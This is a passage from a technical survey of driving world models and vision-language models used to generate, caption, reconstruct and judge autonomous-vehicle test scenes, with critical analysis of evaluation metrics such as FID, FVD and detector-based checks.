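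Waymo shows its cars meeting an elephant, a tornado and a lorry that blocks the road facing the wrong way. It also converts ordinary dashcam video into input for its driving system and says this gives the highest degree of realism, since the scene comes from real footage. That is true of the view ahead, but the laser scan and side views are largely generated, because a dashcam records no distances and usually nothing to the sides. Waymo's evidence consists only of demonstration videos, without image scores, drift measurements or a comparison of its system's behaviour in generated and real scenes.

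*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Wayve, a British developer of driving systems, that has 8.4 billion parameters and generates up to five camera views together. The model takes the car's action as a speed and a curvature, other road users as 3D boxes, and the road as a list of categories, such as the number of lanes, the speed limit, the type of junction and the state of the traffic lights. A tester can therefore ask for a junction with a red light, but cannot use these categories to place a stop line at an exact distance.

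Russell and colleagues gave the model only some of the boxes in each training scene, so it learned that vehicles without a box may appear. They also did not link boxes from one frame to the next, so the model had to work out which boxes belong to the same car. Both choices make the model flexible, but they also make the layout a less reliable record of what is in the scene.

GAIA-2 also compresses its video unusually heavily, encoding each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, over eight frames, as 64 numbers. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 17 pixels tall, about half the height of a patch. The decoder therefore has to reconstruct the person and eight frames of their walking from a small set of numbers.

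Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, an NVIDIA model from 2025, generates clips offline as training data. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that it improved perception and driving policies, and OmniDreams was trained on an enlarged version of the Cosmos-Drive-Dreams dataset. Because the clips do not have to respond to a driver, generation speed and chunk length matter much less.

*Point as Skeleton* generates a new frame at every simulator step instead of generating video in chunks. If the model receives only the current layout, it cannot tell where each vehicle is heading, and slow or half-hidden vehicles tend to freeze. If it also receives forecast layouts, vehicles move properly, but the forecasts leak into its memory. If the policy then changes its plan, the memory still contains traces of a future that never happened.

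The solution is to save a copy of the half-finished frame before adding any forecasts. The model uses the forecasts to finish the frame, then discards that version and starts the next step from the saved copy. To limit drift, the method also projects coloured laser points from the log into each view as a guide. It reached an FVD of 58.3 on nuScenes, against 82.8 for the next best model compared, though the models used different image sizes and inputs. Relying on laser points limits the method to streets that a car has already scanned, so it loses some of the freedom that distinguishes a world model from a reconstruction.

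### Traffic that reacts to the car

All the layout-driven designs need something outside the image model to move the other vehicles, either the log, whose vehicles cannot react to the tested car, or a separate traffic program. Seo, Seo and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST trained a model that also generates the traffic's movements (*BirdDreams*, November 2026).

BirdDreams generates two videos at once from a single front-camera image: the ordinary camera view and a simple overhead map, with coloured lines for the road and boxes for vehicles. Movement is easier to learn from the map because its scale is the same everywhere. Its 480 pixels cover 69.3 metres, so a car that moves one metre moves about seven pixels at any distance. In the camera view, the same metre might be 100 pixels at one distance and 20 at another. The networks for the two videos exchange information at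 every layer, so the camera video can use vehicle positions from the map, and the map can use traffic lights from the camera video.

The map also controls the car's motion in the video. The program shifts and rotates the latest map along the requested path to show how the scene would appear to move if everything else stood still. The model then adds the traffic's own movement. On 200 clips from a public NVIDIA dataset, the average distance between the path in the video and the real one was 3.83, compared with 5.88 for a version of OmniDreams without a layout. If these are metres, the better figure is still about the width of a lane. Some of that is measurement error, because the researchers had to estimate the path from the video.

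The map is centred on the car and extends only about 35 metres ahead, which the car covers in 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h and in one second at 120 km/h. Beyond that distance, the model can use only the camera view.

Seo and colleagues show examples in which a following car slows after the tested car cuts in, and a crossing car stops when the tested car fails to yield. To measure this, they asked 25 people to compare videos from BirdDreams with videos from a version of OmniDreams retrained without other vehicles in its layout. Both models received the same road map, and the tested car departed from its recorded path in the videos. Each person saw 15 pairs from a pool of 119, for 375 comparisons in total. People found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of the comparisons and in the retrained OmniDreams in 24%.

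They could also mark what was wrong with the video they had rejected. The percentages are shares of all 375 comparisons.

| Fault marked | BirdDreams | OmniDreams without vehicles in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| No suitable reaction to another car | 11% | 19% |

Only the losing video in each comparison could receive these marks, which makes the winning model look better on every row. People marked a missing reaction in nearly half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost (11 of 24 percentage points) and in a third of those that the other model lost (19 of 57). BirdDreams is clearly better at keeping cars solid and on the correct side of the road, but the evidence that it reacts better is weaker, even though it was designed to react.

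Reactive traffic also makes a single run less informative. With the same starting image and the same path for the tested car, BirdDreams produced a collision with one random seed and none with another. A tester would therefore have to repeat each test and report how often it ends in a crash. This variation isn't a defect, since real traffic varies too.

Seo and colleagues describe GAIA-4, which Wayve announced in August 2026, as a model that follows a recorded scene and can add road users who respond to the car. CausalDrive, also from 2026, focuses on how other vehicles respond when the car acts differently than it did in the log.

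| Model | What sets the road | What moves other road users | What its developers have made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | A map drawn into each camera view | The log or a separate traffic program | Code, weights and scores |
| Waymo World Model | A layout, a text prompt or a recorded drive | The layout or the model | Demonstration videos |
| GAIA-2 | Categories such as the number of lanes | Boxes, or the model where boxes are missing | A technical paper |
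| Point as Skeleton | A map and stored laser points | The log or a rule-based traffic model | Code and scores |
| BirdDreams | The starting image, or a map if supplied | The model | A paper with scores |

### Whether learned motion can be trusted in a crash

A video model learns how things move from its training footage, and driving footage contains very few crashes. *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that generate traffic layouts struggle with difficult scenarios because open datasets consist mostly of safe, ordinary driving. A video model with the same gap in its training data may show a car stopping in half the shortest distance physically possible, or sliding sideways to avoid a collision. In the BirdDreams study, the comparison model's most common fault was cars that slid, vanished or passed through objects.

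If nearly all the drivers in the training video give way when someone cuts in, the drivers in generated reactive traffic probably will too. A driving policy that forces its way into gaps would then pass tests it should fail.

The layout-driven designs address the first objection by not letting the image model control motion. In AlpaSim, the physics program moves the car, and the simulator can detect a collision from the positions of the boxes, whatever the images show. An image model that doesn't account for friction therefore can't shorten a braking distance. This is a strong reason to prefer OmniDreams to a model like BirdDreams for testing whether two vehicles collide.

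The separation is incomplete, though. The traffic program can make a lorry brake, but the image model determines whether its brake lights come on, since the layout doesn't include them. A box fixes a pedestrian's position, but the image model also has to supply the leg movements and the direction of the head. The training video covers the last half second before an impact less than any other part of a run, so the images are probably at their worst when the system is making its final attempt to avoid the crash. If the traffic program is itself a learned model, Zhou and colleagues' criticism applies to it directly.

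Developers can also add the missing cases to the training data. In a September 2026 talk, summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, the computer vision researcher Andreas Geiger reported that driving world models can follow an unskilled driver's commands if their training mixes real video with simulated examples of actions real drivers rarely take. This addresses the car's own unusual manoeuvres but does less for collisions, because a model that learns crashes from a simulator can be no more accurate about them than the simulator's physics.

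General world models are improving quickly. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced a newer generation of the models on which OmniDreams builds, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists advanced physics among the features of Genie 3's successor. Better physics in these models would reduce the sliding and vanishing, but it would not by itself give the right stopping distance for a particular lorry on a wet road. That depends on the load, the tyres and the brakes, whose effects can't be read from a picture. Neither NVIDIA nor Seo and colleagues have compared generated collisions with measured ones, so a tester who needs an impact speed still has to calculate it with a physics engine.

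## What vision-language models do in building and checking scenes

An image model needs captions for training, prompts for generation and a way to filter out bad outputs. People cannot do this work by hand for millions of images, so developers use VLMs and ordinary language models. These models describe recorded clips, propose changes to a scene, turn reports and requests into runnable scenarios, and judge the finished images. A mistake in any of these jobs can enter a test unnoticed, because the image still looks clean or the simulation still runs.

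### Describing: captions that later act as controls

A video model can follow the word "fog" only if it has trained on clips whose captions mention fog. The captions for *NVIDIA OmniDreams* came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA asked it to describe the scenery, weather, driving behaviour and traffic separately for each of seven cameras. The published example describes a night drive on a well-lit city road with lane arrows, a round yellow sign, a billboard and a dry surface. At three captions per camera for every ten seconds of video, the smaller of the two training sets alone has about 37 million captions, so people can have checked only a tiny share.

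OmniDreams trained on the 200-word caption 70% of the time and the 40-word caption 10% of the time, so a tester who types "rain at night" gives it a much shorter prompt than those it usually trained on.

Errors in the captions also affect what the video model generates from a prompt. Suppose the captioner often described light drizzle as "overcast". The video model would learn that overcast streets can be wet, so a tester who asked for an overcast day could get a wet road. The layout protects lanes and vehicles from such errors, but weather, light and road surface depend on the text.

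### Proposing: a language model chooses what to change

In the weather edits described earlier, people wrote the list of conditions. *DILLEMA*, by Baresi, Hu and colleagues, automates that choice by chaining three models. A captioning model describes the image, for example as a dark, foggy street with a grey car. A language model then receives the caption and a description of the task, lists what could change without altering the correct answer, suggests replacements such as a white car, snow and sunlight, and writes a new caption. ControlNet generates a new image from that caption and the edges of the original image.

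The language model rewrites the whole caption because swapping single words can produce nonsense. For example, replacing "tundra" with "desert" in a caption about a snowy day produces a description of a snowy desert.

The language model never receives the image. If the caption mentions a road and two cars but omits a pedestrian at the kerb, the new caption will probably omit the pedestrian too. The edge drawing is then the only input to ControlNet that shows something was there.

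The researchers tested this on SHIFT, a dataset of simulated driving images, so the results are weak evidence about edits to real photographs. They made 10,000 edited images and ran DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on the original and edited versions. They scored both against the original labels, assuming that every object had stayed in place. They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether the edits had preserved the road, vehicles and pedestrians in 100 images. Five workers answered each question, and an answer counted only if at least four agreed.

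| Class | Pixels labelled correctly, original | Pixels labelled correctly, edited | Images in which people found the class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 99% | 90% | 92 of 93 |
| Vehicles | 97% | 87% | 24 of 24 |
| Pedestrians | 72% | 38% | 11 of 13 |
| Pavement | 97% | 38% | not asked |
| Lane lines | 83% | 48% | not asked |
| Traffic lights | 76% | 21% | not asked |

The largest drops are in classes that nobody checked. DeepLabV3 labelled 27% of the pavement pixels in the edited images as road. This is a dangerous mistake if the images still show pavement, but correct if ControlNet generated tarmac there. ControlNet could have done so because an edge drawing fixes the line of the kerb but not the surface on either side.

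The pedestrian result is also uncertain, because with 13 usable answers the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 96%. If 15% of the pedestrians disappeared, that would account for about 11 points of the 34-point drop in accuracy. The network may be responsible for the rest, or the remaining pedestrians may have moved or changed shape.

The average overlap score falls only from 85.32 to 72.45, so it does not reflect most of this damage. A class's overlap score cannot exceed its accuracy, which averages about 35% across the 23 classes on the edited images. The published average therefore probably gives more weight to common surfaces such as road and sky.

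Baresi and colleagues also applied DILLEMA to ImageNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. People accepted 99.7% of a random sample of edits, but only 82.7% of the edits that the classifier ResNet18 misclassified. These figures are hard to reconcile because ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the edits. If 17% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all the edits were invalid, not 0.3%. The surveys may have asked different questions. Either way, invalid images are more common among a test's failures than in the test as a whole, so a random sample understates the share of failures that are invalid.

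Retraining DeepLabV3 on the edited images raised its accuracy on edited pedestrians from 38% to 62% and its overlap score on the original images from 85.32 to 88.76. The edits were therefore useful for training, even if some were invalid as tests.

### Translating: from a request or a crash report to a scenario

A simulator needs exact roads, starting positions and speeds, but a tester usually starts with a sentence describing the scenario. *Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes OmniTester, a system that turns such sentences into simulator scenarios. Given a request such as "Generate 5 scenarios with a fork", a language model first writes a detailed description of each junction. It then lists the points and the roads connecting them, and SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, turns the list into a complete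 road network. In a separate call, the language model chooses where and when each vehicle starts and where it goes.

For less common roads, such as motorway exits, a VLM describes overhead pictures of real ones, and the program gives the language model the closest match as an example.

Lu and colleagues requested ten scenarios of each of three kinds. On a single attempt, 70% to 80% were usable, and most failures were formatting errors in the files. With up to three attempts, all worked. Repetition alone could explain the improvement, since three independent attempts that each succeed 75% of the time produce at least one success in 98% of cases. Without SUMO's conversion tool, none worked, because the language model left out connections and invented settings that SUMO doesn't have.

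"Usable" means only that SUMO could load the files. A second language model checks whether the scenario matches the request, but Lu and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with it. They also rebuilt one crash, a rear-end collision that pushed one car into another, from its written report.

In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) tried to reconstruct crashes in the CARLA driving simulator using 100 randomly chosen crash reports from the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Their program converts the road layout from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, into a format CARLA can use. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then estimates where the two vehicles started by working backwards from the reported speeds, directions and point of impact. If the model places a car off the road or facing the wrong way, the program sends it the error and requests a new estimate.

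Thirty-five reports failed at the map-building stage. Seventeen had bridges or other height differences that the conversion flattens, ten lacked information and eight gave an inconsistent location. Another 13 produced no collision. The program reproduced the remaining 52 crashes, all between two vehicles and none on a bridge or in a tunnel.

A crash counts as reproduced if it happens within five metres of the reported place and each car is going straight or turning as reported. The point of impact on each car must also be within two clock positions of the reported one, where 12 o'clock is the front. A reported head-on impact therefore still counts if the cars meet at their front corners.

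These checks test how the crash ended more than how the cars approached it. Many combinations of starting position and speed lead to the same impact, but they differ in how early one driver could have noticed the other. That difference can determine whether a driving system in the same situation stops in time. Salsabil and Elbaum propose replacing one of the cars with a driving system but do not report doing so.

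Many reports also contain a sketch, which a VLM can use. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) describes a pipeline that gives GPT-4o mini the written summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules. The model fills in a form using a fixed vocabulary, and templates turn the form into CARLA scenarios with varying speeds, positions and timing. All the weather and road entries matched those in forms prepared by people, as did 98% of the vehicle movements and 97% of the rules that the test should check.

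An accurately completed form can still omit important details of a crash. For example, the only options for time of day are "daytime", "nighttime" and "not mentioned", and the templates set daytime to noon. If low evening sun had blinded a driver, the simulated crash would happen under a high sun, and the "daytime" entry would still count as correct.

Safa and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the scenarios. Across 2,000 variants, the runs consistently produced the violations in the reports, such as running a red light. This could mean that Autoware has a defect or that the scenarios left no lawful option. Running a simple, careful driver model through the same variants as a control would help to separate the two explanations.

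Dashcam video records the approach, which a report lacks. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) recovers road-work scenes in 17 US cities from ordinary dashcam recordings, with real distances and map positions. Recovering the scenes relies more on geometry than on language. The resulting closed-loop tests give the driving policy object positions instead of images, so they test its planning but not its perception.

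Another check is to compare a set of generated crashes with real ones. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), uses a VLM to suggest which collisions are likely in a given scene, which brought the mix of crash types closer to the real one. It also retrieves records of real crashes to guide how the vehicles move. Generated drivers still react too rarely. An emergency response occurred in 32% of real crashes but only 22% of generated ones, and the share fell to 12% without the retrieved records. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) questions more broadly whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

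### Judging: a model decides which images to keep

Testers ask a VLM whether the requested edit happened, whether the scene is plausible and whether anything has vanished. There is little evidence on whether people agree with its answers. Nobody checked the VLM judgments of edited weather described earlier. For ExceptionDrive, people rejected 3% of the hazard images that a VLM had approved, but that figure does not measure what share of the bad images the VLM caught.

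In *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios*, Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues used a diffusion model to paint a pedestrian into each of 1,439 street photographs, specifying the person's age, sex, skin colour, shirt colour and action. They then used CLIP, a pair of image and text networks that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to find the best-matching value for each attribute. They kept only the 649 images in which all five values matched the request.

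A human evaluator judged 69.2% of a sample of all the images to be correct, against 87.5% of a sample of the kept ones. For 143 of the images, the published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Human judged it correct | Human judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP kept the image | 58 | 7 |
| CLIP rejected the image | 41 | 37 |

CLIP caught 37 of the 44 wrong images, or 84%, but also rejected 41 of the 99 correct ones. It agreed with the human on 66% of the images, while accepting every image would have matched the human on 69%. Overall agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a filter. The share of wrong images caught matters more, because a new image takes about eight seconds to make and a tester can easily replace correct ones that were rejected.

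Discarding images can still distort the test. CLIP recognised a brown shirt in only 5% of the 195 images for which the researchers had requested one, so the filter removed nearly all of them. That leaves almost no examples for testing whether a detector misses people in brown clothing. The filter also did not check the pedestrian's size, position or contact with the ground.

### Which errors a judge is likely to miss

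To judge a video, a model has to notice changes over time. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*. They gave more than 25 VLMs short sequences of frames from driving videos and asked seven multiple-choice questions about each sequence, such as whether the car was speeding up. Eight people answered the same questions. The best VLM got 57% right and the best person got 65%.

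The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of cases it found. A perfect score is 1. The models tested included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the captioner for OmniDreams.

| Question | All VLMs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, stopping or stopped | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Traffic light present | 0.61–0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76–0.89 |
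| Curved road | 0.40–0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40–0.74 |
| Following another vehicle | 0.29–0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60–0.80 |
| Direction of travel | 0.08–0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Speed | 0.12–0.32 | 0.15 | 0.22–0.49 |
| Speeding up or slowing down | 0.07–0.25 | 0.09 | 0.27–0.40 |

People also did badly on the last three questions, so the models' low scores are partly due to the questions themselves. The correct answers came from captions rather than the car's sensors, and a phrase such as "high speed" has no exact meaning. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

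Even so, a judge with these weaknesses would probably accept the snowy videos described earlier, in which the car brakes as if the road were dry. Sending it more frames may not help, since accuracy stopped improving after three or four. Accuracy was also higher with frames one second apart (0.59) than a fifth of a second apart (0.51). But at one frame per second, the judge can miss a pedestrian who disappears for half a second between frames.

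The low motion scores do less harm to the OmniDreams captions, because the layout determines how the car and the traffic move.

VLMs also have problems with single images. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), who also made ReactBench-AD, used CARLA to create sets of images that differ in only one respect: whether a pedestrian is present, how many there are, which side of the road one is on or which way one is walking. They ran the images through small VLMs and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer to test whether these facts can be read directly from the network's internal numbers.

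The probes could detect a pedestrian's presence almost perfectly at up to 20 metres, but less well at 30 to 50 metres. They were less reliable at detecting the number of pedestrians, and could barely detect walking direction in any of the models. Training a model on driving questions did not change this pattern. A judge with the same limits could fail to notice that a distant pedestrian had vanished or now faced away from the road.

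In other cases the network encoded the information but the model still answered wrongly. One model did little better than chance when asked which indicator was flashing on a lorry five metres ahead, although a probe could read the answer from the network almost perfectly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the information never reaches the network's last layer. A correct answer to "Is there a pedestrian?" is therefore weak evidence that the same model can tell which indicator is flashing on a lorry.

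All these models had fewer than 4 billion parameters because the researchers wanted models that could run in a car. Judges can run in a data centre and be much larger, so the study is useful for choosing which errors to test for, but it doesn't show how often a large judge makes them.

### When the judge and the generator share a blind spot

Filtering images with a vision-language model reduces the share of wrong images only if the model rejects them more often than correct ones. Filtering therefore does not reduce the share of images with a kind of error the model cannot detect.

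Suppose 1,000 edited images include 100 with pedestrians in the wrong clothes and 50 that have lost a distant pedestrian. The judge catches 84% of the clothing errors, as CLIP did, but cannot detect the missing pedestrians, so it rejects 41% of those images along with 41% of the correct ones. About 547 images remain. The share with the wrong clothes falls from 10% to 3%, but the share with a missing pedestrian, the error that matters most for safety, rises from 5% to 5.4%.

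Such blind spots are likely when the model that checks the output and the model that generates it have a common origin. The diffusion model that Gannamaneni and colleagues used takes its text guidance from CLIP, which also classified its images. CLIP's classification matched the requested age or sex in about 84% to 90% of cases, which the researchers take as a possible sign that both models handle these attributes well. But agreement would be just as high if both models represented old people inaccurately in the same way. In the pipeline by Safa and colleagues, GPT-4o mini checks its own draft against the crash report, so if it misread the sketch the first time, it may well do so again.

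The drizzle example shows how captions could cause the same problem. If the captioner labels drizzle "overcast", the video model learns to generate drizzle for that word. A tester who asks for an overcast scene would then get drizzle, and a judge from the same family of VLMs would also describe the wet street as overcast and approve it.

Using a judge from a different developer helps with errors peculiar to one model, but VLMs from different developers also share weaknesses, as the low scores on motion and walking direction suggest. A check that doesn't rely on a VLM's answers is safer. For example, the road-overlap validator described earlier compares shapes, and an object detector can count the pedestrians before and after an edit.

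Testers can also measure which errors a judge misses by planting errors in the images. They could take matched CARLA images, remove a pedestrian from some of them at 10, 30 and 50 metres, and count how often the judge detects the change. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such weaknesses. Its program renders car interiors with known contents, such as an unfastened seat belt, and keeps altering the scenes that a VLM describes wrongly. It reached failure rates up to ten times those of random scenes. The method could also be applied to street scenes, because it needs only a simulator that records what it has drawn.

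The number of planted errors limits what such a test can prove. If a judge catches all of 100 planted disappearances, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also holds only for the distances, lighting and kinds of object the testers included.

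## Measuring whether images look real and show the intended scene

Developers also score generated images with formulas and with neural networks that do one narrow task, such as finding cars. Most published scores measure how real the images look, but a test depends at least as much on whether they show the intended scene.

A generated image of a straight street could pass for a photograph but have its left lane line half a metre too far to the right. A lane-keeping system that centres itself between the lines would then drive 25 centimetres off the true centre of the lane, and the test would record that as the system's mistake. Another image of the same street might have the washed-out colours of an old game engine but show every line and car in the right place. A system that drives badly on it may be reacting to the colours, but the test at least compares its path with the lane it was shown.

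### Scores that need a matching real frame

The oldest scores compare a generated image with a real frame from the same place and moment. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) uses only the difference between pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a solid lane line 15 centimetres wide covers about 0.7% of a 1,280 by 704 image. Moving the line changes twice as many pixels, since its old position becomes road. If the line has a brightness of 0.8 and the road 0.3, the MSE is 0.0034 and the PSNR is 24.6. If the washed-out image is correct except that every pixel is 0.1 too bright, its MSE is 0.01 and its PSNR is 20.0, so it scores worse than the image with the wrong lane.

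SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two images by average brightness, contrast and how closely their patterns of light and dark match. Identical images score 1. Extra brightness doesn't change the patterns, so the washed-out image scores about 0.98. The moved line lowers the score only in the windows along its old and new positions, about 2% of the picture, so that image also scores about 0.98.

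LPIPS passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. It tolerates small changes in texture that PSNR penalises, so it better measures how realistic an image looks. But LPIPS also averages over the whole image, so a single misplaced line still has little effect on the score.

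A shifted view usually has no real frame to compare it with, as in the tests of ReCamDriving by Li and colleagues. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of driving video models, works around this by building one 3D scene from the generated video and another from the real one. It then moves a virtual camera along the same new path in both and compares the renderings. The reference is also a shifted view with blur and holes, so a generated video can score better by having the same faults.

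Comparing a world model's video with the recording frame by frame can also mislead, even on the recorded path. If the car ahead braked in the log but turns off in the generated video, the frames differ although both outcomes are plausible. A fairer question is whether each outcome is about as likely in the generated videos as on real roads, which is the question in the subtitle of *DriveOddsBench* (2026).

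### Scores that compare whole sets

FID (Fréchet inception distance) does without matching frames because it compares one set of images with another. A network trained on photographs turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The program calculates each feature's average over the real set and how the features vary together, does the same for the generated set, and measures the distance between the two:

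d² = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(S_r + S_g − 2 · (S_r^½ · S_g · S_r^½)^½)

Here m_r and m_g are the averages for the real and generated sets, S_r and S_g are tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

d² = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where s is the spread, or standard deviation. If the real values have mean 0 and spread 1, and the generated values have mean 1 and spread 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. FVD applies the same formula to features of whole clips, so it also reflects motion.

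A missing pedestrian hardly changes such a score. Suppose one feature is 1 when an image contains a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and 300 of 1,000 real images contain one. If the model omits the pedestrian from 10 of those 300 images, the feature's mean falls from 0.300 to 0.290 and its spread from 0.458 to 0.454, which gives a distance of 0.00012. Dividing this by the feature's variance puts it on the same scale as the example above and gives 0.0006. A slight brightening that moved the mean of one other feature by a tenth of its spread would add 0.01, about 17 times as much.

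The score also cannot detect errors that cancel out. If the model removes the only pedestrian from 10 images and adds one to 10 images that had none, the mean and spread of this feature stay the same, although 20 images are wrong.

Small objects lose more detail because the FID network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Russell and colleagues generate frames of 960 by 448 pixels for GAIA-2, and resizing them shrinks a pedestrian 17 pixels tall and 5 wide to about 11 by 2. They therefore added a distance based on a newer network, DINOv2, which takes the frames at nearly full size, and found it less noisy than FID. For motion, they found that a score based on the movement of tracked points matched people's preferences better than FVD did.

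FID and FVD values from different papers are hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists published nuScenes results for models at resolutions from 128 by 192 to 576 by 1,024 pixels. MiLA and GeoDrive both have an FID of 4.1, but their FVDs are 14.9 and 61.6. DriveDreamer-2 has an FVD of 55.7 in that list and 127.1 in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

The gap is even wider for Vista, whose FVD is 89.4 in the survey and 675.7 in *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which used more varied clips from the internet. *DrivingGen* calculated each FVD from 200 clips. The usual video network returns 400 features per clip, so 200 clips give a rough estimate of how the features vary together.

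### Checking the content with a detector or lane finder

A content check runs a perception network on the generated image and compares the output with a reference. The reference is the layout if the street was generated from one, or the source image if the image was edited, as in the road-overlap validator for weather edits. A lane finder would detect the moved line about half a metre from its place in the layout. The washed-out image would pass as long as the lane finder still worked with its colours.

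The reference has to describe the same thing as the network's output. Russell and colleagues ran a segmentation model on GAIA-2's videos and measured how much its masks of vehicles and pedestrians overlapped with the boxes GAIA-2 was given as input. A person fills perhaps half of the box around them, so even a perfect image would score only about 0.5 for pedestrians. The score can show whether a model improves during training, but its absolute value means little.

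Detector errors also affect the result. Suppose a layout calls for 1,000 pedestrians and the image model omits 20 of them. If the detector finds 90% of the pedestrians that are present and reports one in 1% of the places where there is none, it will report about 882, leaving 118 apparently missing. The image model omitted only 20 of those 118, or about one in six.

Running the same detector on real video shows what score to expect if no pedestrians are missing. If it finds 90% of the pedestrians there and 88.2% in the generated images, dividing the 1.8-point difference by 0.89, the detector's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, gives an omission rate of 2%. This works only if the detector finds real and generated pedestrians equally easily. If it found 92% of the pedestrians that were generated, its score would be 90.2%, higher than on real video, and the 20 missing pedestrians would go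 unnoticed. This can happen, since Faster R-CNN had a lower miss rate on inpainted objects than on real ones.

Liang and colleagues calculated such a ceiling for most of their measures, but the published scores for OmniDreams have none. On real video, a 3D detector scored only 44.7 out of 100, and a network that judges cropped vehicles had an average confidence of only 56%. A score of 33 on generated video is therefore about three quarters of the detector's score on real video.

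Checking whether the car in the video follows the requested path is harder, because a program must first estimate the camera's path from the images. Zhou and colleagues compared several such programs on 20 videos from Vista. The average distance from the requested path was 14.6 with one program and 16.8 with another, partly because the first could not process three of the videos. The two best models in their benchmark differ by only 0.5 on this measure, which is too little to tell them apart with such a program.

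The evaluation uses a program that returns a path for every video, since dropping the videos where tracking fails would help the models with the worst images. When the program loses track, it continues the path at the last known speed with small random turns. This keeps the comparison fair, but for a badly damaged clip, part of the measured path comes from the program rather than from the video.

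### Benchmarks of driving video models

Liang and colleagues scored driving video models on 24 measures, covering image quality, 3D consistency, how driving policies respond, how well perception networks perform, and human ratings. The table orders six models by FVD. The detection and map columns come from networks trained on real images, and the vehicle column gives the average confidence of the network that judges cropped vehicles.

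| Model | FVD (lower is better) | 3D detection | Map of the road | Vehicle appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 58 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 28.0 |
| OpenDWM | 90 | 22.0 | 27.6 | 34.0 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 24.2 |
| X-Scene | 180 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| DreamForge | 190 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| MagicDrive | 222 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Real video | – | 44.7 | 40.6 | 56.1 |

Five of the six models rank in the same order on FVD and 3D detection. The exception is OpenDWM, which has the most convincing vehicles and the second-best FVD but the lowest detection score, so a developer who chose by appearance could easily pick the model that scores worst on detection.

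The table can't show why. OpenDWM may place cars wrongly, or it may draw them correctly but in a style missing from the detector's training data. Liang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, since OpenDWM was trained on several datasets and the detector on only one. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 received real frames as part of their input.

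Human raters favoured appearance. Ten people scored videos from 1 to 10 for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour, producing 26,808 ratings in over 930 hours. They watched each video beside its depth map, object masks and 3D boxes, which gave them more information than the people who scored single images for Baresi and colleagues. OpenDWM scored highest for realism, at 2.76, and DiST-4D scored highest for physical plausibility, at 2.58. With average scores of 2 to 3 out of 10, the raters found none of these models close to convincing. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

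Zhou and colleagues tested 14 models, from commercial video generators to models built for driving, using 400 clips. One group of clips came from the internet and the other from driving datasets that include the car's real path. Kling 2.1, a commercial generator, ranked first in both groups. The overall rankings in the two groups were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.84 calculated from the published ranks.

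Individual measures agreed much less. CogVideoX had the third-best FVD on the internet clips but came 12th overall. At least one road user vanished for no plausible reason in 23% of its videos, the highest share of any model. The exact share is uncertain because a VLM made that judgement from three frames.

Based on the published figures for clips with a known path, the rank correlation between FVD and how closely the video followed the path was only 0.07. UniFuture had the second-worst FVD but followed the path second best. The weak correlation may be partly because not every model can take a path as input. Even so, the FVD ranking was almost useless for finding a model that follows the path a test specifies.

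Zhou and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of videos. The image measures matched people's choices closely, while the path measures matched less well, probably because of errors in the path estimates.

These rankings cannot confirm those of Liang and colleagues because the two benchmarks have no model in common. The only finding they share is the broader one that no model is best at everything.

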